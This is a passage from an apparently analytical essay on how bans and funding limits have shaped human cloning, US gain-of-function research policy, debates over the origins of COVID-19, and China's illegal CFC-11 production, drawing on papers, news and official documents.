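The steps up to this point are the same whatever the clone is for. In reproductive cloning, which aims to make a child, a doctor would then transfer the embryo to a woman's womb. To obtain stem cells, which can turn into any tissue, researchers instead take the embryo apart and grow its inner cells in a dish. They hoped that patients' bodies would not reject tissue grown from their own cloned embryos.

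Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) described in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* how they made Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. They fused 277 eggs with udder cells from a six-year-old ewe. Only 29 of the resulting embryos developed far enough to use, and one of the 13 ewes that received them became pregnant. The team also cloned sheep from fetal and embryonic cells. Across all three experiments, 62 per cent of the fetuses died before birth, compared with about 6 per cent after natural mating.

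Monkeys were harder to clone. In January 2018 a Shanghai team announced the first two cloned by Dolly's method, using cells from a fetus. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that the team had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. Copying a living adult would require adult cells, and the two babies the team produced from those soon died, according to Science News' *Baby macaques are the first primates to be cloned like Dolly*. A year later, *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reported five surviving clones of a 16-month-old macaque.

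In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied rhesus monkeys and found one reason why so many clones die. Some of the chemical marks that switch genes on and off in the donor's cell persist in the embryo, and the placenta grows abnormally. They therefore removed the inner cells of an ordinary fertilised embryo and replaced them with those of a cloned one, so that the fertilised embryo would supply the placenta. One healthy male was born and was still alive after two years.

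| Experiment | Surrogates | Pregnant | Born alive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, adult cells (Dolly) | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells (2018) | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, adult cells (2018) | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Long-tailed macaque, young adult's cells (2019) | 65 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaque, usual method (2024) | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaque, replacement placenta (2024) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

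The last row looks promising, but one animal is far too few to establish a success rate. The 2019 experiment used 325 embryos. If human cloning succeeded at the same rate as that experiment, each surviving baby would require about 65 embryos and 13 surrogate mothers, and roughly two in three pregnancies would fail.

### National laws and a European protocol

Governments began outlawing human cloning within months of the news about Dolly, although nobody had yet tried it. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and it took effect in 2001. Britain and Germany did not sign, though both prohibit reproductive cloning at home. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the country's rules on embryos did not cover those made without fertilisation. Parliament closed the gap with a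 new Act within three weeks.

The United States is the most important country without a national ban. The House of Representatives voted twice to outlaw all human cloning, for research as well as reproduction, but the Senate never agreed. Some US states have their own bans. At the federal level, the main barrier is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which claimed authority over cloning soon after Dolly's birth became known. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, quotes a 1998 letter in which the health secretary, Donna Shalala, conceded that this authority did not settle whether to prohibit cloning altogether. It would only delay experiments until basic safety questions were answered, and some people disputed that the FDA had this authority at all.

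Many other countries have never banned reproductive cloning either, according to the Stanford law professor Henry Greely. He adds in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that some governments have more pressing concerns.

### The failed treaty

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists no proposal to permit it. The delegates disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for stem-cell research. Costa Rica, the United States and more than forty other states wanted to ban all human cloning, because research cloning creates embryos in order to destroy them. Fourteen states, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about research.

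Supporters of a total ban also feared that if laboratories perfected the cloning of embryos for research, it would be easier for someone to implant one. The legal scholar Rosario Isasi disagreed, telling Medical Xpress (2016) that ethical safeguards left no way to move from research to reproduction.

In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Britain, China and Japan voted to postpone, apparently because they preferred having no treaty to risking a total ban. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides came no closer to agreement.

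UN members settled for a non-binding declaration on human cloning. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's members supported it. It asks governments to outlaw all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that considers cloning for stem-cell research compatible with human dignity can read this as permitting it. Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, called the declaration ambiguous, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity. Britain voted against it, along with China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, several of which had strong research programmes to protect.

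There is still no worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, although no government defended it. Either side could have had a ban on cloned children if it had given way on cloning for research. Nearly all states disapproved of one use of the technique, but that was not enough to produce a treaty when they disagreed about another.

### The people who said they would do it

In the first years after Dolly, several people announced that they would clone a human. Richard Seed, an American physicist, attracted a lot of publicity but seems to have made no attempt. Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, two fertility specialists, promised a cloned baby within two years. Both later claimed to have started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. In 2008, Zavos was still talking about his efforts.

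Clonaid made the most far-reaching claims. The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens told them to clone people, founded it in 1997. Its director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped the work. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it said that a cloned girl called Eve had been born, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children.

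Clonaid never allowed anyone independent to test the children it claimed to have cloned, supposedly to protect the families' privacy. It could easily have supplied anonymous samples from a child and the person it claimed to have copied. Liu and colleagues confirmed the origin of their macaques by comparing 29 short stretches of DNA in each clone, its donor, the egg donor and the surrogate mother. Clonaid produced no such evidence, which is good reason to disbelieve it, especially since experienced laboratories could not yet keep a cloned human embryo alive for a week.

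### Hwang Woo Suk

South Korea came closest to a state cloning programme, but its purpose was medical. Hwang Woo Suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, reported in March 2004 that he had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. In 2005 he reported 11 more stem-cell lines from only 185 eggs. The government funded his laboratory generously and named him the country's first "Supreme Scientist". A law in force from January 2005 prohibited reproductive cloning but allowed licensed research, so South Korea was not defying a ban.

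In 2005 a former member of Hwang's team contacted *PD Notebook*, an investigative television programme. Its reporters obtained samples of the supposed cell lines and found that the DNA did not match the patients'. Many South Koreans were furious with the programme, and its advertisers withdrew. Then young scientists on an online forum pointed out duplicated photographs in Hwang's 2005 paper. Seoul National University investigated and concluded in January 2006 that he had no cloned stem cells. A court later convicted him of embezzlement and of breaking the law on obtaining eggs, and gave him a suspended sentence.

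The fraud lasted less than two years, despite the government's support. It was exposed far sooner than the Soviet biological weapons programme, but Hwang had to publish to become famous, and anyone could examine what he published. A government that secretly cloned a child would have no reason to publish anything. The child would look like any other, and only a comparison with the donor's DNA would reveal the cloning. At present success rates, though, dozens of egg donors, surrogates and medical staff would have to keep quiet.

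### Why there are no cloned children

In 2013, nearly a decade after Hwang claimed to have done so, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. The group had used more than 15,000 monkey eggs while developing its methods. It succeeded with cells from adults the following year, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. Mitalipov never tried to start a pregnancy. Greely is puzzled that the announcements stopped just when cloning a person had become more feasible.

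The main reason no state cloned a human in the first sixteen years after Dolly became public is that nobody could make a cloned human embryo good enough to implant. Laws and conscience therefore had little to prevent until 2013, and only the restraint since then needs further explanation.

Law was probably not the main obstacle, because would-be cloners could have gone to countries without a ban, and only Clonaid is known to have done so. It moved after the FDA intervened, but nothing verifiable came of it. Greely also notes that the laws changed little in the two decades before 2020, so they can't easily explain why the announcements stopped. They may still deter the few people with the necessary skill, most of whom work in universities or clinics that have licences and reputations to lose.

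If revulsion prevents human cloning, it should do so even where cloning is legal, and perhaps weaken as cloning becomes familiar. Companies now clone pets, and a champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies, but no known attempt on humans has followed. That isn't strong evidence against the explanation, since someone can be comfortable with a cloned dog and still be appalled by a cloned child. Mu-ming Poo, one of the scientists behind the Shanghai monkeys, told the Associated Press (*Scientists clone monkeys*, 2018) that the barrier to cloning primates had fallen, but that society would not permit the work to extend to humans. Even if most people disapprove, however, a cloner needs only a small team and a willing client. Neither disapproval nor law prevented a Chinese scientist from producing gene-edited babies in 2018.

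If danger to the mother and child is what has prevented attempts, the prediction is clearer: attempts will begin once cloning becomes reliable. The sheep and monkey results explain why a responsible doctor would refuse. A second cloned ewe at Dolly's institute seemed healthy at birth but panted constantly. Her lungs had not developed properly, and the researchers put her down within weeks. In Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky*, Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, asks who would be responsible for a child born like that. Even a reckless doctor would still need all those eggs and surrogates. The prediction remains untested because nobody has made primate cloning reliable.

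The best explanation for why governments abstained is that human cloning offered them little. A state that cloned its best soldier would wait eighteen years for an adult who was roughly the soldier's twin and might be unwilling to serve. If this is why states abstained, they should have ignored reproductive cloning while funding related work that was useful to them, and they did. South Korea backed Hwang's stem cell research, and Chinese state institutes cloned monkeys for medical research. Demand for cloned human embryos fell after 2007, when scientists learned to turn human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without needing eggs. Cloning is therefore weak evidence that a ban can stop a government from building something it badly wants.

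This explanation works less well for private individuals. Greely notes that some grieving parents might still want a copy of a dead child, and that there are more self-absorbed billionaires than there used to be. We can't tell from the record how much law, revulsion and danger have each deterred such people, because all three have been present throughout. A safe method of cloning would make this easier to judge, since any continued restraint would then have to come from law, revulsion or a lack of interest.

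The prospect of replacement organs may be increasing interest in human cloning. In 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, the founder of a Californian start-up called R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as spare bodies, according to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society. Silicon Canals reports that the company denies he ever made any statement about non-sentient human clones and says allegations that it intends to create human clones are false. In July the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had only had some of his cells turned into stem cells. Neither story shows that anyone has tried to clone a person. But some buyers would pay a great deal for a clone that could supply organs, and no cloning law has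 yet been tested by that kind of demand.

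## Gain-of-function research since 2011: limits on funding in place of a ban

Many respected virologists want to do gain-of-function research, and governments have paid them to do it, whereas hardly any scientist with the necessary skills seems to have wanted to clone a person. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes the field as altering microbes or toxins so that they cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. The aim is to anticipate how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines. Much of this work is uncontroversial, but some experiments are disputed because they could make a microbe more transmissible or deadlier in people, and it might start a pandemic if it escaped.

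No treaty bans even those experiments. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes, and few countries have laws specific to this kind of work. The case is therefore almost the reverse of one state pursuing what others ban, because the United States has restricted research that remains legal in most other countries. The research is also legal in the United States for anyone who doesn't need federal money. The restrictions still matter a great deal because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

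### The ferret experiments

In late 2011 the public learned that two teams with NIH funding had altered H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 570 people known to have caught it, but it almost never spread between people. Each team showed that an altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. None of the ferrets infected that way died. The experiments refuted some virologists' view that H5N1 could never become airborne in mammals, but they didn't prove that either virus would spread between people.

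In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. The following month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. During the pause, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication, the advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both studies.

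When the researchers ended their pause in January 2013, they advised colleagues to resume only where governments had decided the conditions for the work. Because the United States had not, laboratories there and foreign laboratories using American funding were supposed to wait longer. A Dutch team could therefore restart sooner with European funding than with an NIH grant.

### The Dutch export licence

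The Dutch government used export controls instead. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to *Science* would count as exporting sensitive technology, which required a licence under European Union rules on dual-use goods. He argued that the rules exempt basic research, but applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

Fouchier then challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court ruled against him in 2013, finding that the exemption did not cover his work. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, because he had already received the licence, and did not decide whether the exemption covered his work.

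Unlike a funding rule, an export licence requirement applies no matter who paid for the research. But it controls only what leaves the country, so the Dutch government could have used it to block the paper, though not to stop the experiments.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In the summer of 2014, accidents at American government laboratories made the laboratories' safety assurances harder to believe. One laboratory potentially exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, another shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It could only ask privately funded scientists to pause such experiments. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them.

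NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals for research expected to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The review panel considered only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, and in its first few years it examined just three projects.

In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy, which merged the 2017 rule with older ones from 2012 and 2014, as NIH explained to grant holders. COGR, an association of US research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the list of microbes and experiments needing review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that NIH then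 withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, and that by 9 May no other agency had issued new instructions.

NIH announced that it would end support for "dangerous" gain-of-function projects in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. According to the University of Maine, which passed the notice on to its researchers, NIH would suspend all other such projects, including collaborations it did not fund, until a new policy was ready. The executive order had allowed 120 days for that policy, which took more than fourteen months.

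The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether. An experiment falls under the prohibition if it meets both parts of a definition:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one.
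- The result could seriously damage public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

The first part applies to any disease-causing microbe, so whether a project meets the definition depends almost entirely on how officials interpret the second. If a project might meet the definition but its scientists think it doesn't, an independent panel must review it before the government funds it. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

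A funding rule can reach much further than the grant itself, because a university that wants any federal money has to accept its conditions. The policy treats different combinations of money and place as follows:

| Who pays, and where the work happens | Position under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| US government, American laboratory | Dangerous gain-of-function work prohibited |
| US government, laboratory in a country of concern | All life-science research prohibited |
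| US government, laboratory in another foreign country | Dangerous work prohibited; other risky work depends on local oversight |
| Private money, American university with federal life-science grants | Not prohibited, but the university must report it every year |
| Private money, American company with no federal funding | Voluntary, though ignoring the rules may cost it federal funding later |
| Foreign money, foreign laboratory | No effect |

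Privately funded research had already been a problem under the 2017 rule. In 2022 NIH asked Boston University why it had not consulted the agency about experiments on a modified coronavirus, and the university replied that it had not used NIH money for them. The new reporting requirement would reveal such work but not stop it. The government acknowledges in the policy that a complete halt would require legislation.

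The prohibition also does not cover research done only on computers, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a microbe on a computer, but not to make it if it meets the definition.

Critics dislike the policy for different reasons. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of these experiments, thinks officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. Both are quoted in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, a surprising focus for a list meant to prevent pandemics, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually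 treat it.

According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the projects are to stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The deadline for doing so is unclear because the July document gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. It could be either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH is also rewriting the laboratory safety guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biological hazards while easing the rules for low-risk work.

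### Whether the work moved abroad

Opponents of restrictions often argue that such rules push research into countries with weaker safety rules. Nobody has produced a good count of gain-of-function projects that moved for this reason. Better evidence shows that other countries were doing similar work anyway. Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands from the start, and in May 2013, more than a year before the American funding pause, a government laboratory in Harbin, China, reported bird-flu viruses that could spread through the air between guinea pigs.

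The most disputed example is the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2014 NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, a grant for research on bat coronaviruses, and federal auditors later traced about $600,000 of it to the institute. The grant began several months before the funding pause, so it can't have been an attempt to escape the pause. The institute was also an obvious partner for studying viruses in Chinese bats. But the grant shows that an American agency could pay for work in a laboratory it had little ability to supervise.

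NIH let the project continue during the pause on condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately, but EcoHealth disputed that. The experiment fits the broad meaning of gain-of-function, but NIH held that the 2017 rule didn't cover it because nobody had shown that the original virus infected people. The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

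In 2018 EcoHealth and its partners, including the Wuhan institute, asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund a more ambitious project on modified bat coronaviruses. The agency refused, and EcoHealth says the work never took place. The refusal stopped American money but could not have prevented the institute from doing its part with Chinese money. Outsiders can't check whether it did.

NIH later asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and did not get them. In 2023 the US health department barred the institute from American funding for ten years. That was the main punishment available to a funder, but it did not affect anything the Chinese government paid for. The 2026 policy ends federal support for all life-science research in countries of concern. This prevents another Wuhan grant but also removes what little right American officials had to ask for records.

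### What outsiders can establish about Wuhan

The search for the origin of COVID-19 shows how much investigators can learn about a laboratory without seeing its records. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, which has both a large coronavirus laboratory and markets that sold live animals. The virus may have passed to people from an animal or escaped during research. An escape need not have involved gain-of-function work, since a researcher could have caught an unmodified virus while collecting or growing it. In 2023 almost all US intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered.

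A group of 27 experts convened by WHO concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for COVID-19, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO (2025) also reports that China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. WHO's director-general therefore kept open both an animal origin and a laboratory origin. In February 2026, 23 of the experts defended their conclusion in a *Nature* article, which University of Nebraska Medical Center excerpted in *COVID's origins*.

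US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes their positions in January 2025, based on a memo the group obtained by suing the government. The CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin. The CIA had only just adopted its position, and did so with low confidence, which in intelligence work means that the evidence is thin or unreliable. News reports at the time said the change was not based on new intelligence.

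In June 2026 the departing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records, including a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory. The assessment concluded that the Wuhan institute had everything necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. That shows a release could have happened, but not that it did. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that the same assessment gave the laboratory and natural explanations equal weight.

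Gabbard's office, ODNI, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, also accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIH's infectious disease institute, of providing millions of dollars for dangerous research in Wuhan. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) contains the accusation and describes the research as widely viewed as the source of the pandemic. The intelligence agencies are themselves divided on the pandemic's origin, which contradicts that description. South Asian Herald's *Gabbard releases declassified COVID origin files reigniting lab leak debate* notes that the release brought no new consensus among them. Fauci denies wrongdoing and rejects the claim that American funding caused the pandemic. The Chinese government rejects the laboratory explanation and has suggested that the virus appeared in the United States first.

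Governments other than China's have also withheld evidence about COVID's origins. When ODNI released two redacted memos in June 2026, it explained in its covering letter that seven other agencies and departments had also held back information (ODNI, 2026). In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), a retired officer who helped review the intelligence disputes the claim that the government can't release more. WHO asked other governments for their intelligence reports but had not received them by mid-2025, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

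The source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was easier to find than that of COVID-19. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so investigators could trace the outbreak to the plant by mapping where the victims had been. Such a map soon becomes less useful when a virus spreads from person to person. Many of the earliest known COVID-19 patients lived or worked near one animal market, but doctors may have found those cases because they looked there. The virus's genome, available since January 2020, has not settled the argument either. Records made by the Wuhan laboratories before the outbreak would be much more informative, particularly lists of the viruses they held. If they had never held a close relative of the pandemic virus, an escape would look much less likely. But China would now have to persuade outsiders that such a list was complete and unaltered.

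### Whether to do the experiments at all

Supporters argue that people can't prepare for dangerous changes in a virus without knowing which changes are dangerous. The ferret studies gave governments a reason to take H5N1 seriously before it could cause a pandemic. Health agencies now look for known warning signs when they sequence viruses from infected animals and people. The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the 2026 policy would make it harder to address infectious threats and respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work.

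Critics reply that the warning signs are less useful than they sound. A change that makes one strain more transmissible may do little in another, and many countries sequence too few samples to notice it in time. Scientists can also learn a good deal from safer experiments, such as those on pieces of a virus that can't reproduce. It is hard to name a vaccine or drug that exists because of the ferret studies, though in most fields basic research often takes decades to lead to such products.

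The main argument for stopping is that even a tiny chance of a pandemic may outweigh these benefits. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, another public health researcher, tried to estimate that chance for work on a deadly, transmissible flu virus. They started with American records, which suggested about two accidental infections for every thousand years of work in a high-security laboratory. They then assumed that an infected worker would start a widespread outbreak between 5 and 60 per cent of the time:

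- 0.2 per cent × 5 per cent = 0.01 per cent
- 0.2 per cent × 60 per cent = 0.12 per cent, or roughly 0.1 per cent

Each year of work in one laboratory would therefore have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They thought such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying the chances by the death tolls gives between 200 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory each year.

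Fouchier answered that ordinary accident rates don't apply to laboratories like his, which have extra barriers and vaccinated staff, and that a virus adapted to ferrets may not spread in people. He calculated that his own work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That figure, more than twice the age of the universe, is hard to take seriously as a practical estimate because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen mistakes. Researchers caught SARS in a Beijing laboratory in 2004, and the mother of one of them died after catching it from her. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also very uncertain, but it would justify caution even if it were a hundred times too high, because the upper end would still be 14,000 expected deaths for each year of work in a single laboratory.

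That argument supports stopping the experiments everywhere, but the United States can only stop funding them. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the new prohibition as protection for American lives, but an escaped pandemic virus would reach Americans from any country. If other funders replaced every cancelled project, Americans would be no safer, and might be less safe if the new laboratories had worse safety practices. Other funders seem unlikely to replace every project, since NIH paid for both ferret studies and their budgets are smaller. Withdrawing the money therefore probably reduces risky research overall, though nobody has measured by how much.

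## Illegal production of the gas CFC-11 in China, 2012–2019

Governments agreed by treaty to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. The gas, once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer and can harm people far from the country that releases it. A few years after the deadline, factories in eastern China were making it again, in breach of the treaty and of Chinese law. Scientists noticed because the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it would have if production had stopped.

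### The gas and the treaty

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a chlorofluorocarbon, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Foam makers use it as a blowing agent, which fills plastic with tiny insulating bubbles as it sets. The gas hardly reacts with anything near the ground, so it survives long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks the rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, according to Associated Press (2018), so a factory's emissions keep destroying ozone long after the factory closes.

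The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and later banned their production, except for a few uses. Rich countries had to stop first, and developing countries, including China, had until 2010. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) counts 198 parties, every state that could join.

The treaty gave governments two practical reasons to join, one of which was trade. *Article 4* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990. A country that stayed out could still make the gases, but it had fewer places to sell them as more states joined.

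The other reason was money from the Multilateral Fund, which since 1990 has paid the extra costs that developing countries face in switching to other chemicals. In 2023 members gave it almost $1 billion for three years. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that they approved $695 million in November 2026. The treaty's technical panel had first estimated that the next three years would require between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, but donors complained that the previous round had far exceeded what countries needed.

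The treaty has no inspectors. Governments report their own production, and a committee looks into suspected breaches and recommends how the country can return to compliance. Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

### A decline that was too slow

Old foam and cooling equipment keep leaking CFC-11 after production ends. The amount they hold, which specialists call the bank, was about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. As the bank emptied, emissions should have shrunk and the concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the concentration fell at a constant rate of 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. The decline then slowed to about 1.0 part per trillion a year by 2015–2017.

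Anyone who knows how quickly nature destroys the gas can turn such a trend into an emission rate. In round numbers, the calculation for 2002–2012 goes like this:

- The atmosphere held a little under 6 million tonnes of CFC-11.
- Sunlight destroyed somewhat less than 2 per cent of that a year, or about 100,000 tonnes.
- The total fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year.
- New emissions must therefore have replaced the other 50,000 tonnes.

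Montzka and colleagues' fuller calculation puts emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year for that decade and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000, plus or minus 5,000.

That figure assumes no change in the winds that carry the gas up to where sunlight destroys it. If those winds had weakened, less CFC-11 would have broken down and the decline would have slowed without any new emissions. In 2016 Montzka's group was still asking in conference talks which explanation was right.

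Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The first was the difference in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres. Northern air always contains slightly more, because most CFC-11 is emitted there and air takes about a year to mix across the equator. After 2012 the difference grew by 50 per cent, but it did not grow in computer simulations that held emissions constant. The second measurement came from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia every autumn. Other industrial gases from the region had long risen and fallen together in its samples, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

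The simulations also showed that changing winds explained part of the slowdown, so emissions might have risen by as little as half the first estimate. That would still be thousands of unreported tonnes a year.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Demolishing buildings also releases the gas from their insulation, but these emissions should rise slowly and begin in rich countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. For leaks from old stock alone to explain the measurements, the share of that stock escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years.

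The extra emissions were easier to detect because the ban was complete. In the late 1980s, when production was legal and the world emitted about 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, an extra 13,000 tonnes might have gone unnoticed, since it would have been less than 4 per cent of the total.

### Turning a concentration into a location

Scientists could not identify the country from global figures, and Mauna Loa is too far from Asia for measurements there to narrow the source much further than "eastern Asia". To identify the country, they needed stations close enough to detect a plume of polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. There were two such stations, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on Hateruma, a small island in the far south of Japan.

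These stations measure the air many times a day. When the wind comes off the open Pacific, they record a low, steady background level. When it has crossed a source, the reading jumps. A single jump says little, since the air may have passed over several provinces on its way. The method therefore combines thousands of readings:

1. A weather model traces the air in each sample backwards over the preceding days or weeks.
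2. It calculates how much a tonne of gas released at each point on the map would have raised that reading.
3. A computer then searches for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the readings, high and low.

If air that has crossed Shandong province regularly arrives with high levels of CFC-11, while air that has crossed only Korea does not, the calculation will place the source in Shandong. Errors in the weather data make the estimated locations less precise, and emissions from neighbouring districts that lie along the same winds are hard to tell apart.

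Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from Shandong and neighbouring Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions, and nobody has identified where the rest came from.

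Tracing the emissions depended a good deal on luck. Rigby and Western point out in *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that the two stations would have missed factories a few hundred kilometres further west or south, as well as any in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

### The foam makers

Investigators identified companies using CFC-11 before researchers used wind models to trace the emissions to particular provinces. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published *Blowing It*, which presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11 to make foam. The group had contacted 25 companies. It later obtained foam from companies it had investigated, and independent laboratories confirmed that the samples contained the gas. The New York Times also found evidence of the trade in Shandong in 2018.

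Traders told EIA that most of China's foam industry used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. As sellers, they may have exaggerated how common this was, but EIA calculated that use on this scale could account for most of the emissions in the 2018 study.

The treaty may have helped create demand for CFC-11 by restricting a substitute. Many foam makers had moved to HCFC-141b, which does less damage to ozone but which the treaty's members are also phasing out. Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* reports EIA's suggestion that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms switched to CFC-11 as supplies of HCFC-141b shrank and officials enforced the ban laxly.

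### Denial and enforcement

China's environment ministry promised "zero tolerance" and said it had begun an inspection shortly after the media reported the illegal trade, according to China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance*. In autumn 2018, police arrested three people at an illegal plant in Henan province, according to the trade publication Cooling Post.

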